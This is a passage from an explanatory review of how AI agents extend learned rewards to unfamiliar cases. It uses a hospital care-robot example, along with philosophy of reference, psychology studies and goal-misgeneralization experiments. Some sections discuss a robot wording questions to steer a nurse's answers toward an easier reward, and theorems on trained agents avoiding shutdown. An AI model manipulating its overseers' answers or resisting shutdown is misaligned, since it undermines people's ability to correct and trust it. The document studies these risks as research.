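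The agent looks for signs that its model is incomplete. If two harvests match on every feature that it thinks affects the reward, but the rewards differ, the reward must depend on something else. The agent might then ask, "Other than high yield and high protein, what else do I care about?", and the expert might answer, "bad publicity". If two pieces of advice seem to contradict each other, the agent infers that the circumstances differed in some way it couldn't see, and asks what changed. The expert also volunteers advice when the agent has been doing badly. Each message contains at most one unfamiliar term, because the number of possible causal models grows extremely fast as variables are added.

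The expert doesn't explain everything about a new feature, so the agent uses default rules to fill the gaps. It keeps its model as simple as the evidence allows and changes it as little as possible after a discovery. It looks for a reward function that fits all the rewards and advice it has received, and assigns a reward of 0 to any combination of features for which it has no evidence.

On the ward, that default would select r3. Once "report" and "calm" both affected the reward, the robot would have evidence about patients with both signs and patients with neither, and would assign a reward of 0 to patients with only one. The default also depends on the scale. Rewards in the random test problems ranged from 0 to 50, so 0 was the worst possible value. If the designers had expressed the same preferences on a scale from −50 to 0, the default would have given every untried combination the best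 possible value, so it fails the wording test.

The barley agent can recover from a bad default because it takes 30% of its actions at random and receives the true reward for each one. A ward robot has no such source of correct rewards for mixed cases, and few hospitals would let it experiment by sedating patients at random.

Innes and colleagues tested their agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and over two million possible states. The agent started with two of the variables and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of trials and messages from the expert. The table gives the policy error for the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst. Policy error is the expected reward lost by following the agent's final policy instead of the best one, averaged here over 100 runs.

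| Agent | Error on best problem | Error on worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, which adds new variables | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Never changes its starting model | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but forgets earlier conclusions each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With more advice, the agent improved faster at the beginning but did not reach a better final policy. An expert who tolerated hardly any mistakes sent up to 15 times as many messages, and the error on the best problem rose from 0.34 to 0.51. Each message replaced a trial, so the total reward fell from about 70,000 to 49,000.

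The expert in these experiments is a program with a full description of the problem, including the true reward, and its advice is always sincere, competent and relevant. The results show that an agent can acquire an extension from someone who already has one, but a nurse who has never thought about mixed cases has none to pass on. The agent can also observe any new feature as soon as it hears the name, which is plausible for temperature but less so for dignity.

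### Feedback based on mistaken beliefs

A nurse who knows what matters can still give a misleading label by misreading a case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Taking their approval at face value rewarded the wrong behaviour. But if the designers know that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can correctly conclude that the evaluator wants it to hold the ball.

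Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator values outcomes by adding up weighted features. An outcome x has feature strengths λᵢ(x). The evaluator sees only an observation o, and believes that the strengths are εᵢ(o). If Rᵢ is the weight on feature i, then

true value of x = Σ λᵢ(x)Rᵢ

feedback on o = Σ εᵢ(o)Rᵢ.

A belief model consists of the features, the true strengths λ, the believed strengths ε, and the set of weights the designers consider possible. The designers know the belief model and the feedback, and want to find the true values.

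A change d to the weights is invisible if it makes no difference to the feedback, meaning that Σ εᵢ(o)dᵢ = 0 for every observation o. Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of differences Σ λᵢ(x)dᵢ that invisible changes make to the values of outcomes, counting only changes that the designers haven't ruled out. The feedback is compatible with the true values plus any of these differences, and with nothing else. The ambiguity vanishes when no invisible change alters the value of any outcome. If the designers don't rule out any weights in advance, this happens exactly when the feature list of every possible outcome is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed in.

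The ward's rewards fit this form with the three features "report", "calm" and "both". The weights are (1, 0, 0) for r1, (0, 1, 0) for r2 and (0, 0, 1) for r3. Suppose a nurse whose true reward is r3 judges recordings of patients. Sedated patients wear a monitor that shows their pulse, but most other patients don't. When a patient without a monitor reports comfort, the nurse assumes the patient is calm.

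| Recording | Actual features | Features the nurse believes in | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Report without calm, no monitor | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Calm without report, monitor | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Report without calm, monitor | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the robot has only the first three recordings and assumes the labels are accurate, it will adopt r1 and start coaxing reports out of patients. A designer who knows the nurse's beliefs can see that the second recording adds nothing to the first, so the labels establish only that the three weights sum to 1 and that "calm" has weight 0. Moving weight from "both" to "report" would not change these labels, so r1 and r3 both fit. The last recording shows that "report" has weight 0, which leaves only r3, even though the nurse still misjudges the second recording.

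Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which an evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability in a piece of code. The feedback is then compatible with a reward that favours vulnerabilities. Showing the evaluator another piece of code, with a vulnerability they do notice, removes this ambiguity.

Assumptions about the weights can also remove ambiguity. In another of their examples, a child called Alice rates stories that vary in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories determine all four weights. Three are enough if the designers know that her weights for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites, because that fact replaces the fourth story. On the ward, a designer might assume that "both" has no weight of its own. A 0 for "report without calm" would then leave only r2, and the robot would sedate patients for a nurse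 who holds r3. So the calculation can show no ambiguity only because the designer's assumption excluded the right answer.

Designers seldom know exactly which concepts an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore define one belief model as covering another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other allows. They prove that a model covering the evaluator's true model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any weights in it that fit the feedback give the correct value for every outcome, so the designers can recover the evaluator's values without knowing the evaluator's concepts.

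It is enough for covering that a linear translation from the designers' features to the evaluator's works for both the actual outcomes and the evaluator's beliefs about what they saw. As a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal features of large AI models, because interpretability researchers have found that linear maps can extract human-interpretable concepts from these features.

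A model with more features has a better chance of covering the evaluator's concepts, but it usually needs more feedback. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of patient. If any reward over these kinds is possible, the evaluator has to judge 1,024 independent cases to remove the ambiguity. Designers can reduce this number by assuming that many features don't interact, but this is the kind of assumption that excluded r3.

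The theory also requires every outcome to have a definite strength for each of the evaluator's features, even if the evaluator can't work it out. That is reasonable for the correctness of an attempted mathematical proof, one of Lang and Forré's examples, but less reasonable for "comfortable". If that is the nurse's only feature, the designers have to enter its strength for a patient who reports comfort but has a racing pulse. Entering 1 gives that patient the same value as r1, and entering 0 gives the same value as r2 and r3. A covering model with finer features lets the designers leave this number open until the nurse labels such a patient, but the label helps only if the nurse has a settled view.

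### Waiting for a more considered answer

A nurse without a settled view could take some time to think. London and Mohseni's theorem on refining one's values gives a reason to expect this to pay. Suppose an option A, currently worth U₀(A), turns out to have two parts. After reflection, the agent gives them values u₁ and u₂, and thinks that A would lead to the first part with probability q. The theorem's condition that current values match expected later ones, called the reflection principle, then becomes

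U₀(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂].

If A was among the agent's best options, reflection can't lower the expected value of its best option, and it raises that expected value if the agent thinks the parts might differ in value.

The ward assigns a value of 10 to a patient at ease, with a 90% chance that the patient is awake and a 10% chance that the patient is sedated. If the ward thinks reflection is equally likely to lead to values of (11, 1) or (9, 19), where the first number is the value of being awake and the second is the value of being sedated, then the reflection principle holds, because both pairs average 10 when weighted by those chances. After thinking, the ward will choose wakefulness, worth 11, in the first case and sedation, worth 19, in the second. Its expected value rises from 10 to 15, so it has good reason to think before acting, even though it can't predict which policy it will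 choose.

Thinking takes time, and patients need care in the meantime. If each round of reflection causes the same loss, and the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, the best policy is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next round is at least as large as the loss. The robot can give the ordinary treatment while it waits.

The reflection principle fails if the ward expects to be misled. Suppose it is about to attend a sales presentation for sedatives and expects to hold the values (9, 30) afterwards. These average 11.1 instead of 10, so the theorem doesn't apply.

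However, some kinds of influence satisfy the principle. Suppose a persuasive consultant tosses a coin and, depending on the result, talks the ward into (11, 1) or (9, 19). Each option still averages 10, and afterwards the ward will think its best option is worth 11 or 19. But the coin carries no information about what the ward cares about. By the ward's present expectations, wakefulness and sedation are each worth 10, whichever one the consultant recommends, so the real gain is zero, although the formula gives 5.

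London and Mohseni exclude such cases by restricting their theory to reflection that makes an agent's existing commitments more precise. They treat experiences that transform a person's preferences as a separate subject. With that restriction, the theorem does support deferring to later judgments, provided the robot aims to serve the ward's values. But somebody still has to judge whether a change of mind makes existing commitments more precise or transforms the person's preferences, and the theorem provides no test for telling them apart.

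### Answers that depend on the question

Stuart Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed from preferences that don't exist yet. A nurse may already have a firm view about polite patients with racing hearts but never have had a reason to mention it, and asking would reveal it. Another nurse may have no view until the robot asks, and may then form one that depends on how the question is worded.

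For example, if the robot asks, "Should we believe patients who say they are comfortable?", the nurse says yes, and the robot gives "report without calm" a 1. If it instead asks, "Should we ignore a racing heart because the patient is too polite to complain?", the nurse says no, and it gives the same situation a 0. Armstrong points out that an agent that can predict how each question shapes the answer is in effect choosing its own reward.

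The robot may also have reason to prefer one answer. If the label is 1, it can coax a report out of every patient and score 1 each time. If the label is 0 and it gives r2 and r3 equal weight, it can expect only 0.5. A robot that treats the nurse's answer as settling its reward, and tries to maximize that reward, will therefore ask about believing patients.

One remedy is to make the robot treat answers as evidence about a preference that already exists. If it knows that the nurse will say yes to one wording whatever they think, it learns nothing from the answer and gains nothing by asking the question that way. This works well for preferences that people have but haven't expressed, but it can't work when the preference doesn't exist, because then the answer isn't evidence of anything.

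The hospital could instead have someone else write the questions, or have the robot ask both versions and accept a label only when the answers agree. These precautions make manipulation harder, but if the two wordings keep producing different answers, the robot has learned that the nurse has no settled view and still has no label.

### Extending the labels safely

People can't label every case, so a program might try to extend their labels from easy cases to harder ones. It would have to find the human concept behind the labels in a machine's predictive model, a task that AI safety researchers call ontology identification. Arguably, doing this safely would require more knowledge of human values than the labels contain.

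Suppose the program starts with correct yes-or-no labels for some easy cases and has two guarantees. It never answers yes when the right answer is no, and if the right answer is yes for any case outside the easy set, it finds at least one such case. Each new yes must be correct, so we can add it to the labels and run the program again. If the number of cases is finite and both guarantees hold in every round, the process stops only when it has found every yes, so the right answer for all the remaining cases must be no. A program that could safely extend the labels by one case at a time could therefore be used to answer the question correctly for every case.

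How we should extend a concept to strange cases seems to depend on what we want from it. If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would pass every ordinary health check but starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. The same operation on a diamond would preserve everything we value in it. A program trained only on ordinary dogs and diamonds would have to distinguish these two cases. It is hard to see how it could do so if its labels contain no information about why we care about dogs or diamonds.

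The argument doesn't prove that safe extension is impossible. Its premise is also very strong, since the guarantees must hold even when the question's meaning is unclear. Anyone who doubts that "Is the dog healthy?" has a right answer for a mirror-image dog already has a reason to reject the premise for such cases.

A more practical reply is to leave ambiguous cases unlabelled. Many cases that people can't check may still have clear answers, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault after someone has tampered with the cameras. The program could extend the labels to these cases and answer "unclear" for the rest. A planner could then choose only plans that lead to a clear yes. It wouldn't need an answer to whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt is still the same diamond, because it could choose a plan that keeps the diamond intact.

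Proponents of the argument answer that knowing when to defer also requires knowing our values. Moving a dog, turning it round and mirror-imaging it are all simple geometrical operations, but only the mirror-imaging should make the program answer "unclear". The program could avoid this difficulty by labelling a new case only when its label follows logically from the old ones, which would be safe but might not extend the labels very far.

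Leaving the mixed cases unlabelled would lead the care robot to choose the ordinary treatment, as the worst-case rule does, with the same loss if r1 is right.

### From asking people to a procedure

The people on a ward may also disagree. Reflection sometimes helps, as it did for the arborist and the baker who wanted the same orange. In London and Mohseni's model of bargaining, two parties who care about different parts of a good can each get twice what an even split would give them. A patient who wants to be believed and a doctor who wants a steady pulse might find a treatment that satisfies both, but refining the options doesn't guarantee that such a treatment exists.

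If the disagreement persists, the result depends on how the hospital combines the answers. Suppose two of five people hold r1, two hold r2 and one holds r3. In a vote on the three rewards, r3 comes last. But if they vote on each mixed case separately, "report without calm" and "calm without report" both get a 0, because only the two supporters of r1 would give the first a 1 and only the two supporters of r2 would give the second a 1. Those two labels together are r3. The robot therefore gives the ordinary treatment if they vote on each case, but coaxes or sedates if they vote on the rewards, depending on how the hospital breaks the tie between r1 and r2.

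"Ask people" therefore becomes a selection principle only when somebody specifies whom to ask, what to tell them, who writes the questions, how long they have to think and how to combine their answers. Any of these choices can change the extension. A designer who already knows what each procedure would produce can pick the one that gives the answer they want, which would fail the circularity test. A hospital can pass the test by settling the procedure before anyone knows the result, provided that the robot has no influence over the questions.

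A procedure settled in advance can also have a justification that doesn't depend on its result. Patients have some claim to decide how a hospital treats them, even on questions that nobody had thought of before. They don't need to have had a preference already, because they can decide when the question comes up. But this argument supports whatever they decide, so if the same patients had voted for r2, it would have supported sedation.

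## How people extend concepts and values: studies and historical cases

A hospital that asks its staff about mixed cases hopes to learn what they already think, or would think after some reflection. Whether people have such answers is partly an empirical question. Physics is a good first case because we know exactly how the old model changed.

### Newton's "mass"

In Newton's physics, mass did two jobs. A body's mass stayed the same however fast the body moved, and its momentum equalled its mass times its velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity does both. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same at every speed, but rest mass times velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed:

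relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. He thought we should see the word as "partially referring" to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and he called this partial denotation. It differs from ordinary ambiguity, where someone who says "bank" usually means either a riverside or a business. On Field's account, each time Newton wrote "mass", the word partially denoted both quantities and fully denoted neither.

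Newton's sentences can still be true. A sentence containing "mass" is true if it is true on both readings of the word, false if it is false on both, and has no determinate truth value if it is true on only one.

| Sentence | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| This object, weighed on a balance, has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms | true | true |
| Taking a body from one velocity to another needs more force if its mass is greater | true | true |
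| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | true | false |
| The previous two sentences are both true | false | false |

The last row shows that Newton's theory was definitely wrong, even though neither of the two claims it combines is definitely wrong. The first two rows resemble the care robot's old record, where every extension gives the same answer.

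Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, using an older expression, "heavier than". Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, and people compared things almost only at the Earth's surface, where the two are almost exactly proportional. A 3-kilogram stone on the Moon has more mass than a 1-kilogram stone on Earth but weighs about half as much. On Field's account, there is no fact about whether the Moon stone is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. Newton's physics split "heavier than" into distinct relations, Einstein's then did the same to "more massive than", and later physics may do the same to terms we use now.

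### Replies to Field

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton had meant rest mass, and that "mass" isn't ambiguous in modern physics either. Someone who accepts Lewis's natural properties could also say that the word referred to whichever quantity is more natural. Usage has moved towards Earman and Fine's view. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, describes a decline in the use of relativistic mass over the previous fifteen years, with more physicists calling rest mass simply "mass". But Brown attributes the decline to particle physicists' habits and to arguments about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners. Those are reasons to use the word one way from now on, not evidence of what Newton meant. Physicists can choose a definition for convenience because they keep both quantities and can calculate with either, but a robot can't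 follow two rewards that favor different actions.

Another reply is that reference is more robust than Field's example suggests. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, compares it to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and the bag weighs 51, we conclude that there are ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its referent through a large change of theory if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. This is a good answer to philosophers who think that every change of theory changes what its words refer to. It doesn't remove Field's difficulty, because relativity supplies two candidates, each of which fits half of what Newton believed. That case is closer to a bag weighing 52.5 grams, which fits ten coins and eleven equally well.

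In 1979, David Papineau raised a different problem, which starts from Field's suspicion that many current scientific terms are indeterminate too. If "rest mass" could split one day, checking Newton's sentences against it can't establish that any of them is determinately true. The same goes for rewards, since two patients who count as a single old situation today may turn out to differ in some way that matters. Papineau was less concerned about imprecision by 1996, when he argued in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that theoretical definitions are imprecise but that this doesn't normally make it indeterminate what the terms refer to. Field's view is compatible with this, because it requires indeterminacy only in some cases.

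Steve Leeds accepts that other people's words can be indeterminate but denies that our own can be. One reason is that "'mass' refers to mass" seems true just because of how we use "refers". Field answers that "refers" can share the indeterminacy. Whichever quantity we assign to "mass", we interpret "refers" to match, so the sentence is true either way. People state goals in their own words, so on Leeds's view a nurse couldn't coherently suspect that their own word "comfortable" was indeterminate.

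Philosophers who hold the "epistemic" view of vagueness would presumably say that "heavier than" always stood for one of the two relations, though nobody can know which. Field finds this "beyond belief". The view would be little help to designers even if it were correct, because they can't design a robot to use an answer that nobody can discover.

### One word, several concepts

Perhaps each person has a definite concept, but these concepts vary between people. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for such differences in ordinary words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave half animals to compare and the other half politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and each time the person also guessed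 how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Marti and colleagues allowed for this inconsistency in a statistical model that grouped people by the similarity of their answers, adding more groups only when the data supported them. The model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Depending on the word, the chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. To estimate how many variants they had missed, the researchers used a method from ecology for estimating the number of unseen species. They concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun exist in the population.

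(The paper also puts the average agreement between two people at 50%, with a range of 33% to 62% across words. Random pairs from a large group agree at least about half the time on a question with two options, so the lower figures can't be simple rates of agreement.)

People were largely unaware of these differences. On most questions, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. Their guesses rose noticeably only when actual agreement was above about 80%.

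In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and their answers revealed similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals. Similarity judgments have a comparable weakness, because two people can disagree about whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches.

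These results show disagreement between people. The 88% consistency suggests that individuals do have answers, at least within one sitting. For a hospital, the finding about guesses may matter more than the number of variants, because a designer who expects most colleagues to share their idea of comfort has little reason to spell it out or to ask more than one colleague.

### Prices that depend on the first question

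Consistent answers can still have an arbitrary starting point. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), reported six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple experiences. Armstrong and Mindermann used the best known of these, which involved social security numbers, as an example of irrationality. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes its design. Postgraduate business students looked at products worth between $10 and $100, including wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, so a student whose number ended in 34 considered a price of $34. They then gave the most they would pay. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, recounts that students with higher digits were willing to pay more.

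Each student still priced better or larger items higher, so someone who saw only one student's answers would think they came from stable preferences.

The same thing could happen on the ward. Suppose the robot asks one nurse whether a patient who reports comfort but has a racing pulse is worth 0.2 of a comfortable patient, and the nurse settles on 0.3. It asks a second nurse the same question with 0.8 in place of 0.2, and that nurse settles on 0.7. Both then give slightly lower values to patients with even faster pulses. If calm without a report is worth nothing, the ordinary treatment is worth 0.4, so the robot will give that treatment under the first nurse's labels but coax out reports of comfort under the second's. Each nurse's labels are consistent with one another, so a consistency check wouldn't reveal the problem.

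The strength of this anchoring effect is disputed. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, re-examined it and found very weak effects for common market goods. The research methods blog Data Colada defended the original result. It analysed five studies from the original paper and found p-values below 0.01 in four and below 0.02 in the fifth, a pattern that selective reporting is unlikely to produce. One of its bloggers also repeats the first study with a class each year and reports successful replications.

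A person who doesn't know what a bottle of wine costs might reasonably treat any number as a hint, although Ariely and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results. Even if they're right, the experiment shows only that the first question affects how much people say they would pay, not that they had no preference beforehand. A student might have had a ranking of the products and a rough range of acceptable prices, and the social security number might have determined only where in that range the answer fell. But on the ward, the choice between coaxing and the ordinary treatment depends on that kind of amount.

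### The order of moral cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Their larger follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether enough expertise or reflection would reduce the effect. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

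Each participant rated two cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In both, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone drops a person into its path through a trapdoor. Participants who read Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who read it second rated it 4.2.

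| Pair of cases | Rated them equal, Switch first | Rated them equal, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |

The philosophers were not measurably less affected by the order of the cases than the other participants. Nor were those who specialised in ethics or who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem, though these groups were smaller, so the comparisons are weaker. Half of all participants were told to reflect and had to pause for 15 seconds. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the rest, but the order affected them just as much.

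The wording of the options had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease is about to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described how many would die.

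The later study did not replicate one finding from 2012. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. After one order 62% accepted it, and after the other 46% did. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. General principles may therefore be more stable than verdicts on particular cases.

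Other researchers have since confirmed the order effects in philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, found them in law as well. Across five studies, 1,023 participants decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases, some civil and some criminal, working alone or in groups. Such effects are worrying in law because courts follow precedent, so the order in which cases happen to arrive could influence many later decisions. A hospital committee that ruled on mixed cases one at a time would run the same risk. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes research in which physicians' diagnoses varied with whether they saw laboratory results or examination findings first.

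This is better evidence of indeterminacy within a person than the study of concepts, because the order of the cases was randomly assigned. But it doesn't show that most people are indeterminate. The share who rated Switch and Push equal differed by 21 percentage points between the two orders. If the order didn't shift anyone in the opposite direction, about 79% of people would have given the same answer in both orders about whether the cases were equal. We can't tell which people those were, since each person saw only one order.

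The studies also provide little evidence about where longer reflection would lead. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends philosophers' usual methods partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers them. Philosophers normally compare many cases over months or years, and a minute and a half with a questionnaire is a poor substitute. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote a classic paper on the trolley problem, would change her verdicts if she saw the cases in a different order. To test whether reflection converges, researchers would have to show people the cases in different orders and follow them for a long time to see whether their views grew more alike. The same kind of long-term study would be needed to find out whether the people who disagreed about finches and politicians would come to agree.

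### Anticipating one's own refined values

Some refinements come only with experience, not from reflecting beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative" for experiences such as becoming a parent or gaining sight after being blind. People can't know what such an experience is like until they have it, so Paul concludes that they can't rationally decide whether to have it based on what it would be like.

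Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the change is radical but not that it rules out rational choice. They treat it as awareness growth. A prospective parent doesn't know what all the possible experiences are, let alone which one lies ahead. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness that still lets one function reasonably well, or may learn that the child's sociability affects how much the parent enjoys other people's company. Before the birth, the parent can represent such discoveries only through coarse descriptions and a catch-all for whatever is missing.

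A person's choices can reveal what value they give the catch-all, which covers the cases they can't describe. Suppose someone gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1 and thinks parenthood would be better than childlessness by 10 in every case they can describe. If they still prefer to remain childless, they must expect parenthood to be worse by more than 90 in the remaining cases, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.1 × 90 = 9. That value makes the preference consistent, but the calculation doesn't explain how the person arrived at it.

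Steele and Stefánsson propose that people ask how someone exactly like them, but with greater awareness, would value the outcome. If they aren't sure, they should average the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is, much as in London and Mohseni's reflection principle. This simple average assumes that the new awareness won't change the probabilities of the events. The estimates can come from watching people who have already been through the experience, or from one's own past. Someone who has changed careers before might remember that the surprises were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer this to assuming that the unexpected is always bad, as the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have suggested for interventions in the environment. Steele and Stefánsson's approach would also give an agent's caution about unfamiliar situations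 some basis in experience, provided that the agent had a record of similar surprises to learn from.

They acknowledge that the principle has narrow limits. Under it, people should defer only to a future self whose awareness has grown and who hasn't become less enlightened in any way. If parenthood might also change what someone fundamentally cares about, they should set aside the future selves they have no reason to trust. To identify those selves, they have to judge whether a change makes their commitments more precise or replaces them, a judgment that London and Mohseni's theory also required.

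A person can sometimes predict roughly how good or bad a discovery will seem without knowing what it will be. That may be enough for someone choosing whether to become a parent, but it is less useful to a robot that needs a reward for each new situation. A nurse might expect a new sedative to bring surprises worth −5 on average, and the robot could use that figure to decide whether to try the drug. Once the drug was in use, the robot couldn't tell from the figure which effects to prevent.

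## Experiments on which extension trained networks adopt

A trained network extends its reward even if no one has given it a rule for doing so. If it learned from patients who had both signs of comfort or neither, it will still produce some output for a patient who has only one. In experiments, that output has usually been less random than theorists assume when they treat it, as they sometimes do, as a random draw from everything the training data allow. However, it has often not been what the designers wanted.

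### Is every extension equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether a trained agent would let people shut it down. They define a "training-compatible goal set" as the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal, and assume that training picks a goal from this set with every goal equally likely. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move to other states that it did not visit in training.

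The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a goal assigns 5 to shutting down and 0.2 to each step spent in a certain room, and the agent values each step at 90% of the one before. The agent gets the 5 only once, but staying in the room forever is worth just 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2, so it shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 50 and shutting down worth 0.2, so the agent stays. The swapped goal fits the training data just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training.

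Swapping the rewards often doesn't make an agent that avoids shutdown choose it. If the room is worth 2 per step and shutdown is worth 1, the agent stays both before and after the swap, because even 1 per step adds up to 10, which is more than the 2 shutdown is then worth. With n such rooms, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. With nine rooms, that is 90%. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent gives enough weight to the future. The random choice of goal is one of the assumptions they would like later work to relax.

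Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that equal likelihood needs a more precise definition when there are infinitely many possible rewards. One could limit the range of rewards and divide it into steps, but the result may then depend on which limits and steps are chosen. The care robot's equal weights had the same weakness, since allowing a reward of −1 changed what the robot did. The proof would also work under the weaker assumption that swapping the rewards of two unvisited states leaves a goal's probability unchanged. Even this assumption implies that nothing the agent learned in training distinguishes being shut down from sitting in a room.

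Thorstad's main objection is that models do learn such distinctions in training. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You could walk away, steal it or use it to scare children. You would almost certainly walk away, because you already know about snakes and theft. But if every reward that fits your past were equally likely, the chance of that would be at most one half, and it would fall with each further option. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn to represent and respond to such features, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. It might likewise recognise a new shutdown request as a shutdown request.

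*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that theorems resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. So the number of extensions that recommend an action is a poor guide to how likely a trained agent is to take it. But we can't infer from Thorstad's objection which extension a network will adopt. A network that has learned about snakes and theft has also learned about colours, backgrounds and positions, and its behaviour might depend on any of these. Thorstad grants that performance in unfamiliar situations is imperfect.

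### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the rewards equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This result was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

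Another experiment closely resembles the choice between red and smooth objects. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put them in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line lay on the route to the gem). Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the agents mostly went by colour.

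In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

It isn't always clear that a network has adopted a single extension. The agents had an actor, which picks moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic had learned to assign high value to a location, while the actor had learned to move right. Both fitted the training levels. A designer who inspected only the critic would mispredict the agent's behavior.

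When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Those training levels were also consistent with a reward for getting the coin only in the last fifth. The networks' bias helped in this case, because they didn't adopt that reward.

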